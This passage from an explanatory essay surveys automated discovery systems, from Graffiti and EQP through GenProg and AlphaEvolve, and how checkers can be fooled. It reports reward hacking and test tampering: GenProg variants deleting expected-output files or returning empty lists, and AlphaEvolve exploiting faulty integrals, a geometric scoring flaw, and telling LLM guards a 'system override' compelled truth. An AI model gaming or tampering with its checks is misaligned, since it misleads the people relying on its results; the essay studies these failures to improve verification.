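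It could not, however, find where a law stops holding, because it examined only the values the user had suggested. Zytkow wrote a successor, FAHRENHEIT, to close this coverage gap. FAHRENHEIT kept increasing or decreasing a quantity until the law failed, then narrowed down the point of failure. In a simulated experiment with 0.1 kg of water at 30 degrees and 5 kg of mercury, it found that Black's law holds only if the mercury starts between −18 and 142 degrees. Beyond those limits the water would freeze or boil.

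Other researchers later applied equation-finding programs to new data. Langley writes in *Integrated Systems for Computational Scientific Discovery* (2024) that by 2000, refereed journals had published many discoveries made with the help of such systems.

### Graffiti and the search for counterexamples

Siemion Fajtlowicz, a mathematician at the University of Houston, wrote the program Graffiti in the mid-1980s to produce conjectures about graphs. Each conjecture was an inequality between numbers that can be computed for any graph. One such number is the average distance between two points, counted in edges. Another is the independence number, the size of the largest set of points with no edge between any two of them.

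Inequalities are easy to generate, and Graffiti's first check eliminated most of them. The program kept a collection of graphs and rejected any inequality that failed for one of them. For example, "the average distance is at most 2" fails if the collection includes a long chain of points. When a mathematician refuted a surviving conjecture, Fajtlowicz could add the counterexample to the collection so that the program would not repeat the mistake.

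The survivors included many true but trivial statements. Early versions of Graffiti removed inequalities that followed directly from others on the list. If the list contained a ≤ b and b ≤ c, for example, they removed a ≤ c. A later filter, which Fajtlowicz called the Dalmatian heuristic, kept a new inequality only if it gave a tighter bound than every inequality already accepted for at least one graph in the collection.

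Suppose the list already contains the conjecture that the average distance is at most the independence number. The filter removes the statement that the average distance is at most the independence number plus one, because this is also true but never gives a tighter bound. The filter keeps the statement that the average distance is at most half the number of points, because this bound is tighter for some graphs. For example, in a star of ten points, with one in the centre joined to the other nine, the average distance is 1.8, half the number of points is 5, and the independence number is 9. For many other graphs, the old bound is better.

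This test is more objective than AM's scores for interest because it depends on computed values rather than a programmer's weights. It still doesn't measure whether a conjecture is deep. An inequality that adds information can have a two-line proof or already be in a textbook.

Fajtlowicz circulated the surviving conjectures in a list called *Written on the Wall*, leaving mathematicians to prove or refute them, and they became the subject of dozens of papers. In 1988 Fan Chung proved the conjecture that the average distance is never more than the independence number. Tony Brewster, Michael Dinneen and Vance Faber (1995) tested about 200 of Graffiti's conjectures on every graph with up to ten points, some 12 million graphs, and found counterexamples to more than 40. Graffiti's collection was far smaller, and a search for inequalities that hold throughout a small collection will find some that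 fail on other graphs. These failures misled nobody, because Graffiti's output was labelled as conjecture from the start.

### EQP and the Robbins problem

Logic is the outside standard for a theorem prover. William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory wrote EQP, a theorem prover for statements about equations. In October 1996, it settled a question that Herbert Robbins had posed in the 1930s.

The question concerns Boolean algebra, the algebra of "or" and "not". Write x + y for "x or y" and n(x) for "not x". The order and grouping of a sum make no difference, and the following equation always holds:

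n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

Robbins asked whether a system that obeys this equation and the two rules about order and grouping must also obey all the laws of Boolean algebra. Neither he nor the mathematician Edward Huntington could prove that it must, and Alfred Tarski and his students later failed as well.

Around 1980, Steve Winker, working with the Argonne group, had proved that the answer is yes for any such system that contains two elements related in a particular way. This left EQP to show that every system obeying Robbins's equation contains such a pair. It assumed the opposite and derived new equations, replacing equals with equals, until two of them contradicted each other. McCune chose the search strategy and limited how long the equations could grow. The successful run took about eight days.

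As in AM, the rules that generated EQP's results were also the grounds for accepting them. But the rules of equational logic derive only true equations from true equations, whatever the programmer's taste. The remaining danger was that a bug in EQP's code might have allowed a step that the rules forbid.

A proof is much easier to check than to find, and several people checked EQP's. McCune first used Otter, another theorem prover he had written, to verify the steps. This could catch an error in EQP but was less likely to catch a mistake he might have made in both programs. Bernd Dahn published a reworked proof in 1998 that mathematicians could follow by hand, and Branden Fitelson checked the original with the algebra program Mathematica. Later, Adam Grabowski (2001) and Matthew Wampler-Doty (2010) wrote proofs in Mizar and Isabelle respectively, two proof-checking systems developed independently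 of Argonne's. Isabelle, like Lean, checks every step with a small trusted kernel.

EQP's proof of the Robbins conjecture has the strongest claim of any result in this period to be both new and valid. Experts had failed to prove the conjecture for sixty years, and its statement was short enough to leave little doubt that EQP had answered the question Robbins asked.

### Adam and the yeast genes

Meta-DENDRAL and BACON worked from data that people gave them, but Adam, a laboratory robot that Ross King's group built at Aberystwyth University in Wales, collected its own. *Automated Scientific Discovery* (Kramer, Cerrato and colleagues, 2023), a survey that King co-wrote, calls Adam the pioneering closed-loop system, meaning one that plans experiments, carries them out and uses the results to plan more.

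Adam studied the "orphan" enzymes of baker's yeast, which biologists believed were at work in yeast without knowing which genes encoded them. Adam took an orphan enzyme, looked up genes for the same kind of enzyme in other organisms, and searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. Every hypothesis had the same form, that a certain yeast gene encodes a certain enzyme. In *The Use of AI-Robotic Systems for Scientific Discovery*, Gower, Korovin and colleagues (2024) attribute Adam's autonomy partly to this narrowness, because its simple model of yeast produced only hypotheses that the robot had the equipment to test.

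To test one, Adam grew ordinary yeast and a strain without the gene, each with and without a nutrient chemically close to the enzyme's reaction. If the gene encodes the enzyme, the nutrient should affect the two strains differently. According to the paper's *Supporting Online Material*, Adam grew 24 samples of each combination. A statistical program then tried to tell the two strains' responses apart, and Adam estimated how often it would do as well if the samples were labelled at random.

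King, Rowland and colleagues (2009), in *The Automation of Science*, report that Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. Eighteen passed at the usual 5% significance level. Of those, five were already supported by the literature and another was probably wrong. King and colleagues count the remaining 12 as new and confirmed.

Most of the confirmation came from Adam's own growth measurements, which are indirect. The team ran direct manual tests for one enzyme, which yeast uses to make the amino acid lysine. Adam had proposed three genes for it. The researchers purified the protein made by each gene, mixed it with the enzyme's raw materials and measured the reaction. All three showed the expected activity. The team also built strains lacking two of the three genes at a time. Deleting one of these pairs killed the yeast, which fits the idea that either gene in the pair can stand in for the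 other.

One of the three genes already had published support, so direct experiments backed two of the 12 new hypotheses. In the supplement, one of these two is stated with confidence and the other is qualified with "probably." The other ten may well be right, but the evidence for them is weaker than "confirmed" suggests.

When the team searched the literature by hand, it found good evidence for six of the 20 hypotheses, so these enzymes had never been orphans. Adam's database was incomplete, just as the Erdős database listed solved problems as open. The six hypotheses were not new, but they served as a check on the method because Adam had reached known answers without being given them.

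The search also turned up the probable mistake, which concerned a gene called BCY1. Adam's evidence for it was among the strongest. All 11 nutrients tested affected the altered strain differently, and the estimated probability of so clear a result by chance was below 1 in 10,000. But other biologists had shown that BCY1 helps to control enzymes, and removing a control could change growth just as much as removing the enzyme. Adam's model of yeast contained no control mechanisms, so the program could not generate that explanation. This was a specification error, because the measurements were sound but a change in growth does not by itself establish a gene's function.

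In other cases too, the strength of the evidence did not match whether the hypothesis was true. One hypothesis with good support in the literature failed Adam's test, with a probability of 14%. One of the two new hypotheses that passed the protein test had the weakest result of the 18, at 3.3%.

King and colleagues also consider an objection they trace to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the nineteenth century that a computing machine can do only what people know how to order it to do. On this view, Adam's findings were already implicit in how the team set up the problem. King and colleagues accept that the findings are modest but deny that they are trivial, since biologists had been looking for the genes behind the lysine enzyme for about fifty years. The protein tests support their claim about that enzyme. Even if Adam's hypotheses followed from the set-up, finding out which were true still required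 growing the yeast.

None of these five programs could rewrite the records used to judge it, as EURISKO's rule H59 had done. Meta-DENDRAL could not alter its spectra, BACON could not alter its measurements, Graffiti could not remove counterexamples from its collection, EQP had to follow the rules of logic, and Adam had to accept the yeast growth it observed. These limits prevented tampering, but a test could still be too small or measure something slightly different from what mattered. Adam also did not generate new hypotheses from its highest-scoring ones, so BCY1 remained a single wrong entry that a literature search could catch.

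## Evolved circuits, creatures, antennas and software repairs, 1994 to 2018

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of candidates, often random ones, and scores each one with a checker, called a fitness function. It selects parents, favouring high scorers, and copies them with small random changes called mutations. It may also combine parts of two parents. The offspring form the next generation, and the cycle repeats for hundreds or thousands of rounds. Some later systems use a language model to write the changes instead of making them at random.

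### A circuit that told two tones apart

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used this method to configure a real field-programmable gate array, a chip with a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can reset by writing to the chip's memory. Thompson, who worked at the University of Sussex, used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, which took 1,800 bits to configure. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally give such a circuit a clock to time the input, but this one had none. Each cell reacts in a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times faster than the tones vary, and many people thought the task impossible.

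The checker was physical. A computer loaded each of the 50 candidates onto the chip in turn, played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and measured the output. Apart from some scaling, the score was the difference between two averages:

score = |average output at 1 kHz − average output at 10 kHz|

Much of the work went into designing this score. In earlier experiments Thompson had recorded only whether the output was above or below the chip's threshold for a logical 1, and the search failed because small improvements did not raise the score. He also had to calibrate the two averages, because otherwise a circuit that connected its input directly to its output scored slightly above zero and the search could not improve on it.

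The best of the first 50 random circuits put out a constant 5 volts and scored above zero only because of noise. By generation 3,500 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, but rare spikes continued until around generation 4,100. The run took two to three weeks.

Thompson then looked for the cells that mattered by fixing cells at constant values and leaving them fixed if performance did not suffer. Only 32 of the 100 cells were needed. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet fixing them caused stray pulses or short delays, and fixing one severely degraded the circuit. Thompson suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

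The circuit's performance also depended on the temperature and on where it was placed. It worked perfectly across the 10-degree range it had met during the run, when the chip's case was at about 31°C. When Thompson warmed the case to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the windows, the output flickered briefly for one of the two tones. This is a more gradual decline than Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) describe in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, where they write that the circuit worked only at the temperatures in the laboratory. When Thompson moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. On a second chip of the same model, the original circuit did worse than on the first.

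The circuit is a valid discovery for the task Thompson set. Its score came from real voltages, so there was no simulator to exploit. It also handled tones that were not used to test it during evolution, with a steady low output below about 1.6 kHz and a steady high one above 4.5 kHz. It showed something new about what silicon can do, because it used logic gates as analogue components, which digital designers take care to avoid. If the goal had been a design for mass production, which must work on every chip, the circuit would count as an exploit of a coverage gap, because each candidate was tested on only one corner of one chip in a narrow range of temperatures.

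Thompson proposed closing the gap by scoring each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. He was not certain this would work. The manufacturer soon discontinued the chip, which stalled this line of research for nearly two decades.

Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, resumed this work on a modern chip and found a stronger dependence on the individual chip. They evolved an oscillator, a circuit that emits pulses at a set rate, and loaded it onto three other chips of the same model. It produced no output on two of them and ran at a completely different frequency on the third. A simple hand-designed oscillator ran on all four chips they tried, at frequencies within about 6% of one another. The evolved oscillator was also unsteady on its own chip, where its rate strayed from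 the target by as much as 100 pulses a second. The researchers suggest that one second of testing may have been too short to reward a steady rhythm. They had not yet recreated Thompson's tone detector.

### Creatures that did what the score asked

For their 2018 collection, Lehman and colleagues used mailing lists to ask researchers for first-hand accounts of surprising results. They received 90 and published 32. Four of the published accounts show different ways to reach a high score.

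In 1994 Karl Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks to perform tasks such as swimming in a simulated physical world. The simulator calculated motion in small time steps, using a simple method that was accurate at ordinary speeds but accumulated errors when something moved very fast. Some creatures twitched small body parts so quickly that these errors gave them free energy and drove them through the water at impossible speeds. This was an implementation bug, because Sims meant the simulator to follow the laws of physics and its code did not. After he fixed this and similar faults, the creatures evolved realistic ways of moving.

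Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, and at first scored them by the highest point their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but a few produced tall towers that scored well by standing still. To fix this, Krcah instead measured the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Some very tall creatures then scored nearly ten times better than before. When he watched them, he saw a heavy head on a long pole, which toppled over and swung its foot into the air without jumping. The simulator had measured both quantities correctly, so both failures were specification errors.

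The third case is GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for faulty software. In one experiment it scored each candidate by comparing the candidate's output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many perfect scores appeared at once, but the researchers inspected the programs and found them still broken. One candidate had deleted the files when it ran, and the scoring code gave full marks when there was nothing to compare, so the rest of the population also got full marks. Like EURISKO's rule H59, this was tampering, and it arose from random edits to a program that had permission to delete files.

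In the fourth case the surprising result was valid. In 2015 Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage, so they used a simulation to evolve a large set of gaits. Their algorithm grouped gaits by how often each of the six feet touched the ground and kept the fastest in each group. They assumed it would find no gait in which the feet never touched the ground, but it found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

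Surprise alone is poor evidence of an exploit. Krcah's towers and the elbow-walking robot both met a written requirement in a way that nobody had foreseen. Krcah wanted creatures that jump, and the towers didn't help with that. But walking on elbows was useful to Cully's team, which wanted alternatives for a robot whose legs might fail.

A complete test can sometimes settle whether a surprising solution really works. Babak Hodjat evolved rules for a multiplexer, a device that forwards one selected input signal. One solution seemed to have too few rules to work, and the team suspected a scoring error. They ran the solution on every possible input, and it was right each time because it used the order in which the system evaluated its rules. Few of the problems in the collection are small enough to test this way.

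Lehman and colleagues think that scores which miss the researcher's intention are probably the most common source of surprise in the field. Their collection cannot measure how common such scores are, because they chose the anecdotes for being surprising. They also point out that papers usually describe only the final, successful experiment and leave out exploits that the researchers found and fixed along the way. Exploits that nobody noticed are missing from both the papers and the anecdotes.

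### An antenna tested before it flew

A team at NASA's Ames Research Center also used a simulator to evolve an antenna for the Space Technology 5 mission, a set of three small satellites, each about half a metre across. In a 2006 NASA paper, Linden, Hornby and colleagues list the original requirements. The antenna had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit in a cylinder about 15 cm high and wide. In every direction between 40 and 80 degrees from its axis, its signal had to be at least as strong as that of an ideal antenna radiating equally in all directions. It also had to reflect little power back into the transmitter. Engineers measure this with a ratio that is 1 when no power is reflected, and the limit was 1.2 at the transmitting frequency and 1.5 at the receiving frequency.

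The generator evolved short programs for drawing a wire, with instructions such as "go forward 1 cm" and "turn". It used four copies of the resulting arm to make an antenna. The simulator calculated the antenna's behaviour, and the checker multiplied three penalties:

F = reflection × signal error × shortfall

The reflection penalty depended on the ratio at the two frequencies, the signal error depended on how far the signal strength was from its target, and the shortfall depended on the number of directions in which the signal was too weak. The search minimized F. Lowering the ratio improved the score a lot for designs that missed the requirement, less for those that met it, and not at all once the ratio was below 1.1. A design therefore could not keep improving its score by perfecting the ratio alone.

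While the first evolved antenna was being tested for flight, NASA moved the satellites to a much lower orbit, where they also needed a signal close to the antenna's axis. Four identical arms leave a blind spot there, so the team switched to a single arm. They also ruled out branching wires, which had been hard to build precisely enough, a problem the simulated score did not account for. Because the satellites would spin about 40 times a minute, the team replaced the shortfall penalty with one for unevenness around the axis. Within a month they had evolved a new antenna and built a prototype.

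Engineers then measured the new design in a test chamber at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center and confirmed that it met the requirements. This check was independent of the simulator's errors, so a design that worked only in simulation, like Sims's twitching swimmers, would have failed it. According to *Human-competitive evolved antennas* (Lohn, Hornby and Linden, 2008), three copies flew successfully from 22 March to 30 June 2006 and were the first evolved hardware in space.

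It is less clear how far the antenna surpassed a human design. A contractor had designed an antenna for the same mission by conventional methods. On a model of the satellite, Linden and colleagues measured an efficiency of 38% with two of the contractor's antennas, 80% with one of each kind and 93% with two evolved ones. They estimated that the evolved antenna took about three person-months of work and the contractor's about five. Two years later, Lohn and colleagues, who included several of the same authors, more cautiously described the evolved antennas as comparable in performance to the contractor's. The mission only needed an antenna that met its requirements, and the chamber test had shown directly that the evolved one did.

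### GenProg and patches that only pass the tests

Starting in 2009, Westley Weimer, Stephanie Forrest and others developed GenProg to repair faulty programs automatically. A user supplies the program and a suite of tests, at least one of which the program fails. GenProg makes variants by deleting statements or copying them from elsewhere in the program, concentrating on the parts that run during the failing test. A variant's score depends on how many tests it passes. GenProg accepts any variant that passes them all, and the change that produced it is called a patch. GenProg had no counterpart to the test chamber for checking these patches further. Passing tests is still the usual standard for coding agents.

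Programmers write tests with human mistakes in mind. Lehman and colleagues, who include Weimer and Forrest, describe how random edits can pass such tests without fixing the program. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory gave GenProg a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed because it contains nothing out of order. The tests did not check that the output contained the same numbers as the input. In another project, a limit on processor time led to programs that slept forever, since a sleeping program uses no processor time. The researchers could fix each check once they had seen the failure.

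In 2012 GenProg's developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in real open-source programs, for about $8 each. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined those patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, along with the patches reported for two related systems. RSRepair uses the same kinds of edits as GenProg but picks them at random, without evolution, and AE tries single edits in a systematic order. Qi and colleagues called a patch plausible if the repaired program gave the right output for every test in the suite, and correct if it removed the bug without doing other damage.

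| System | Bugs with a reported patch | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 |

GenProg's count dropped from 55 to 18 because of bugs in the test scripts. Some scripts checked that the program had finished without reporting an error, but not that its output was correct. The further drop to 2 came mostly from a gap in what the tests themselves covered.

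The overwhelming majority of the accepted patches amounted to deleting functionality. Removing a faulty feature can make a failing test pass, and often no other test depends on that feature. Some patches removed features that users wanted, and others introduced security holes.

To find out how much the more elaborate searches added, the team wrote Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It deletes statements, forces a condition to be always true or always false, or makes a function return early. Qi and colleagues report that it did at least as well as all three earlier systems. It found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct ones for 3, which shows that deletion is occasionally the right repair. Kali was the kind of control that AM lacked until Weimin Shen tried a brute-force search. Its results suggest that GenProg succeeded on these bugs largely because the tests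 were weak, and that evolution contributed little.

Deciding whether a patch is correct takes human judgement, and Martin Rinard, the senior member of the team, had a stake in the comparison because his group built competing systems. One of them, ClearView, learns conditions that hold while a program runs normally and patches the program to restore them during an attack. Qi and colleagues judged that ClearView had successfully patched 9 of the 10 security flaws in its evaluation, and that at least 4 of those patches were correct. The figures can't be used to rank ClearView against GenProg, because ClearView was tested on different bugs and had a different aim, to keep a program running under attack. The finding about the test scripts depends much less on judgement, since other researchers can rerun the patched programs and compare the outputs.

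Edward Smith, Earl Barr, Claire Le Goues (who had led the 2012 study) and Yuriy Brun reached similar conclusions in 2015 with a different method. They used small programs written by students, each with two separate test suites. They gave GenProg and a related tool one suite to generate patches, then judged the patches on the other, held-out suite. The patches were unlikely to raise the share of held-out tests that a program passed, and for programs that already passed most tests, the tools were as likely to break something as to fix it. The tools produced better patches with more thorough test suites. The students' repairs also overfitted the tests they could see, and by this measure the tools did no worse than the students.

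In 2016 Matias Martinez and colleagues tried three repair methods, including Java versions of GenProg and Kali, on 224 bugs in Java programs. The methods found patches that passed the tests for 47 of the bugs. After reading the patches, the researchers judged that the methods had found a correct patch for 9 of those bugs.

Generating more tests automatically helps, but the correct output for a generated input is usually unknown. Jinqiu Yang and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem by checking only for crashes and memory errors, which are wrong whatever the output should be. Their filter discarded 321 of 427 incorrect patches that GenProg, AE, Kali and another system had produced. A patch that removes a feature without causing a crash or memory error would still pass.

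Fan Long and Rinard (2016) showed why such filters are not enough. They examined all the patches that two newer systems could propose for a set of bugs. Each bug typically had at most one correct patch, while incorrect patches that passed every test were often hundreds of times more numerous. If there are 100 wrong patches and one right one, a filter that keeps the right one and removes three quarters of the wrong ones still leaves 25 wrong patches. Long and Rinard concluded that a repair system needs information beyond the tests. Their own system, Prophet, learned from programmers' past repairs what a correct patch tends to look like, and tried the most promising candidates first.

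## Programs that search for mathematical constructions, 2022 to 2026

Wrong patches passed GenProg's tests because the tests covered only a few of the inputs a program might receive. Many mathematical questions allow a complete check. A construction is an object whose existence answers such a question, for example a set of points with a required property. In the kissing problem, the task is to arrange as many balls as possible around a central ball of the same size so that all of them touch it and none overlap. Nobody knows the maximum in eleven dimensions, although mathematicians have proved that it is at most 868. But given a proposed arrangement of 593 balls, a computer can quickly measure the distances between all 175,528 pairs.

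A valid arrangement of 593 balls proves that the maximum is at least 593 but does not rule out 594, so this kind of search can improve a bound from only one side. It also works best with a score that reflects small improvements, as Thompson found with his circuits. When Georgiev and colleagues looked for seven infinitely long cylinders that all touch one another, they could have scored each arrangement by how many pairs touched, but they had more success with a score based on how far each pair was from touching.

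### Three systems from Google DeepMind

Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (tables of numbers) takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers by the usual method and 49 with a method Volker Strassen found in 1969. Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor, published in 2022, searched for methods that need fewer. It built each candidate, a list of multiplications, by playing a single-player game. The game started from a three-dimensional table of zeros and ones that encoded the rule for multiplying matrices. Each move subtracted a pattern corresponding to one multiplication, and the aim was to reduce every entry to zero. The program lost one point per move and, if it ran out of moves, further points according to how much of the table was left. A neural network learned from these scores which moves to try.

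This check involves only whole numbers, so it has no rounding errors for a search to exploit. AlphaTensor's best-known result is a method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, which works in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, but not for ordinary numbers. For 5 × 5 matrices in the same arithmetic, AlphaTensor reduced the number of multiplications from 98 to 96, and within days Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer reduced it to 95. The computer scientist Ernest Davis writes in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025) that DeepMind has conceded AlphaTensor was a dead end, because the company could not extend it beyond matrix multiplication.

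FunSearch (2023) used a language model to write its candidates, which were short Python functions. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) counts FunSearch's work on cap sets among the first results on open problems from a search driven by a language model. In dimension n, each point has n coordinates, and each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. Three points form a line if, in every coordinate, their values are all the same or all different. A cap set is a set of points that contains no line. The four-dimensional case is the card game Set, in which at most 20 of the 81 cards can be on the table without three forming a "set".

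Each candidate function gave every point a priority. A fixed program then went through the points in order of priority and added each one that did not complete a line. The score was the size of the finished set, so a bad function produced a small cap set but never an invalid one. In dimension 8, which has 6,561 points, FunSearch found a cap set of size 512, up from the previous record of 496. Anyone can recheck this result. Two points determine the third point on their line, so a program only has to compute that third point for each of the 130,816 pairs and confirm that it is not in the set.

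AlphaEvolve (2025) rewrites whole programs of up to several hundred lines, whereas FunSearch evolved functions of 10 to 20 lines. It needs thousands of samples from a language model where FunSearch used millions. For the kissing problem, its programs propose directions for a fixed number of balls of radius 1, and the checker places each ball's centre 2 units from the origin. Two balls overlap if the distance d between their centres is less than 2. The score, which the search tries to reduce, is the total overlap:

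loss = sum of (2 − d) over all pairs with d < 2

A loss of zero means that the arrangement is valid. Because of rounding, the search could often get only very close to zero, which is not a proof. DeepMind completed the proof by publishing 593 points with whole-number coordinates. The distance between any two of these points is greater than the distance from any of them to the origin. In a triangle formed by the origin and two of the points, the side joining the two points is therefore the longest, so the angle at the origin is at least 60 degrees, which is enough to keep two balls from overlapping. A computer can compare the squared distances without rounding because they are whole numbers. The result raised the record from 592 to 593.

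AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of ordinary numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method. The new method uses complex numbers even when the matrices contain none. Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic soon found a 48-multiplication method that avoids complex numbers.

### The test on 67 problems

Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known result for 23 problems and matched it for 36. It fell short on the other 8.

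The team usually used what they call search mode, in which each candidate program searched for constructions instead of producing one directly. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far. A single call to the language model could lead to a search through millions of constructions. Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average.

The 36 matches include problems whose best possible answer was already known. Some of the matches probably came more from the language model's memory than from search. For one classical inequality, the model needed only a step or two to propose the bell-shaped curve that solves it, and the team took this as a sign that it had recognised the problem.

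An improvement may still fall short of the best possible result. One problem asks how to split the product 1 × 2 × … × N into N whole-number factors so that the smallest factor is as large as possible. Georgiev and colleagues list 20 values of N for which AlphaEvolve beat an existing program. A group that included Tao later calculated the exact answers, which show that 10 of the 20 results were optimal.

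Mathematicians have since beaten some of AlphaEvolve's records. One problem concerns pairs of sets of whole numbers that have few distinct sums but many distinct differences, as measured by an exponent. AlphaEvolve raised the best exponent from 1.1447 to 1.1584, and two later papers reached 1.1731 with methods closer to the original mathematical constructions. In another problem, where the score cannot exceed 1, a quick run of AlphaEvolve reached 0.8962. Two other researchers then reached 0.9016, which prompted the team to run AlphaEvolve for longer and reach 0.961.

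Expert advice helped AlphaEvolve a great deal. A difference basis is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 up to some limit, and the aim is to cover as many numbers as possible with a small set. AlphaEvolve could not beat the record until the team gave it code for a known family of such sets. Another problem was to choose as many points as possible on a 64 × 64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had found 110 points and suspected that 112 were possible, but had failed to find them after months of trying. The team advised AlphaEvolve to look for nearly symmetric arrangements with most of the points near the edge, and after a few days it found 112.

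Advice did not always lead AlphaEvolve to the best possible result. One problem asks for a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which certain sums stay between −2 and 2. AlphaEvolve found a sequence of 200 terms without help and one of 380 with a hint about structure, but the longest possible sequence has 1,160.

In one experiment on sets in finite geometry, AlphaEvolve at first found only constructions well short of the best known one. When the team told it what size was possible, but not how to achieve it, it improved at once and eventually matched the known result. Nobody can truthfully give that hint on an open problem, so matching known results is somewhat weaker evidence of what the system can do on such problems.

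### How the search exploited the scores

On the first problem the team tried, AlphaEvolve exploited a flaw in the checker. The score depended on integrals, or areas under curves, which the checker estimated numerically. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one for which the estimates were badly wrong and the scores impossibly high. The team would now allow only functions made of flat steps of a fixed width, because a computer can calculate their integrals exactly.

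AlphaEvolve later exploited a geometric mistake in a checker. The problem was to find the fewest triangles a large graph can contain, given the share of possible edges it has. Alexander Razborov had already found the answer, a curve on a chart of triangles against edges. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 graphs, each giving one point on the chart. The checker joined neighbouring points with straight lines and scored the area underneath, with smaller areas scoring better. The search soon produced an area smaller than the one under Razborov's curve, which should have been impossible.

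The problem came from joining the points with straight lines. A graph with half of all possible edges need not contain any triangles, while one with two thirds of them must contain at least 22.2% of all possible triangles. A straight line between these two points gives 11.1% at the midpoint, but the true minimum there is 11.9%, because the curve of true minimums bulges upwards between them. AlphaEvolve had placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of these bulges as possible. The graphs were valid and the checker calculated the area correctly, so the error was in the specification.

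Georgiev and colleagues fixed the checker by using a conservative score, which resolves any uncertainty against the candidate. As the share of edges grows, the minimum share of triangles never falls, and it never rises more than three times as fast. The new checker drew a level line to the left of each point and a line with a slope of 3 to the right, then scored the area beneath all of these lines. Razborov's curve, which gives the true minimum, can never rise above the lines, so no choice of points could score better than the curve itself. With this score, the search converged on the right answer.

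The team blocked some exploits in advance. Two nearly parallel cylinders may meet only at a great distance, where rounding errors are large, so the checker required the cylinders to touch within a cube of side 100. At worst, this rule would reject a genuine solution.

A calculation can also be right while the problem is misstated. In the first version of their paper, in November 2025, Georgiev and colleagues reported lowering a bound from 1.4581 to 1.4557. They stated the problem in terms of the largest absolute value of a certain quantity, but the figures belonged to an easier problem that considers only the quantity's highest value, so a function can let it fall far below zero without penalty. The corrected paper separates the two problems and gives 1.4557 for the easier one and 1.4688 for the one originally stated. Both bounds improve on earlier results.

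The team knowingly left a gap in the checker's coverage in a test based on the hardest problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The problem is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that cover a 2,025 × 2,025 grid except for one square in each row and column. The team asked AlphaEvolve for a program that would work for grids of every size but scored it only on sizes that are perfect squares, as 2,025 is. AlphaEvolve found the best arrangement for all of those sizes. On other sizes, the program the team examined was only sometimes optimal.

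One strange exploit involved a logic puzzle in which cheap language models played three guards. One guard always told the truth, one always lied, and one told the truth only about a particular door. A program could ask two yes-or-no questions before choosing a door, and its score was its average winnings. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that should always win the top prize of $110, but it averaged only $83 because the guards misinterpreted the convoluted questions. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. Later programs told the guards that a system override required them to tell the truth, and won $110 every time. These programs tampered with the test by changing how the guards behaved. The checker had underrated a correct solution, and the search got higher scores by manipulating the guards than by improving the logic.

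An unexpected score can also expose a human mistake. The team thought they knew all the numbers for which a certain inequality about polynomials holds, and used AlphaEvolve to confirm it. The results suggested that the inequality holds for more numbers. When they inspected the polynomials, they realised they had overlooked the consequences of one of the problem's conditions. They now propose the larger range as a conjecture, because a failed search for counterexamples does not prove it.

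### Tolerances and exact checks

Checkers that work with rounded numbers often allow a small tolerance, since otherwise they would reject circles that touch perfectly but seem to overlap by a tiny amount. One of the 67 problems is to place circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Suppose there are 26 circles and the checker ignores overlaps of up to 0.000001. Start with a valid packing and enlarge every radius by half the tolerance, or 0.0000005. Circles that touched now overlap by 0.000001, and those at the edge stick out of the square by half as much, so the checker still accepts the packing. The sum of the radii has grown by

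26 × 0.0000005 = 0.000013

The problem allows no overlap between circles, but the code accepts a tiny amount, which is a small specification error. A record that beats the previous one by less than the gain this overlap makes possible may therefore be the old packing with slightly inflated circles.

The remedy is to shrink the radii until no overlap remains. If the checker applies the same tolerance at the edge of the square, subtracting 0.000001 from every radius is always enough, and it reduces the sum by 0.000026. A computer can then store the coordinates and radii as fractions and confirm, without rounding, that every pair of circles satisfies

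(x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² ≥ (r₁ + r₂)²

and that every circle lies inside the square. If the reduced sum still beats the old record, the improvement is real.

AlphaEvolve's first published packings improved the records in the third decimal place, even after the team truncated the numbers. Other groups then refined the packings in later decimal places, and a further run of AlphaEvolve beat their results. At that precision, a checker's numerical tolerance could determine who holds the record, so the comparison means little unless every packing passes the same exact check.

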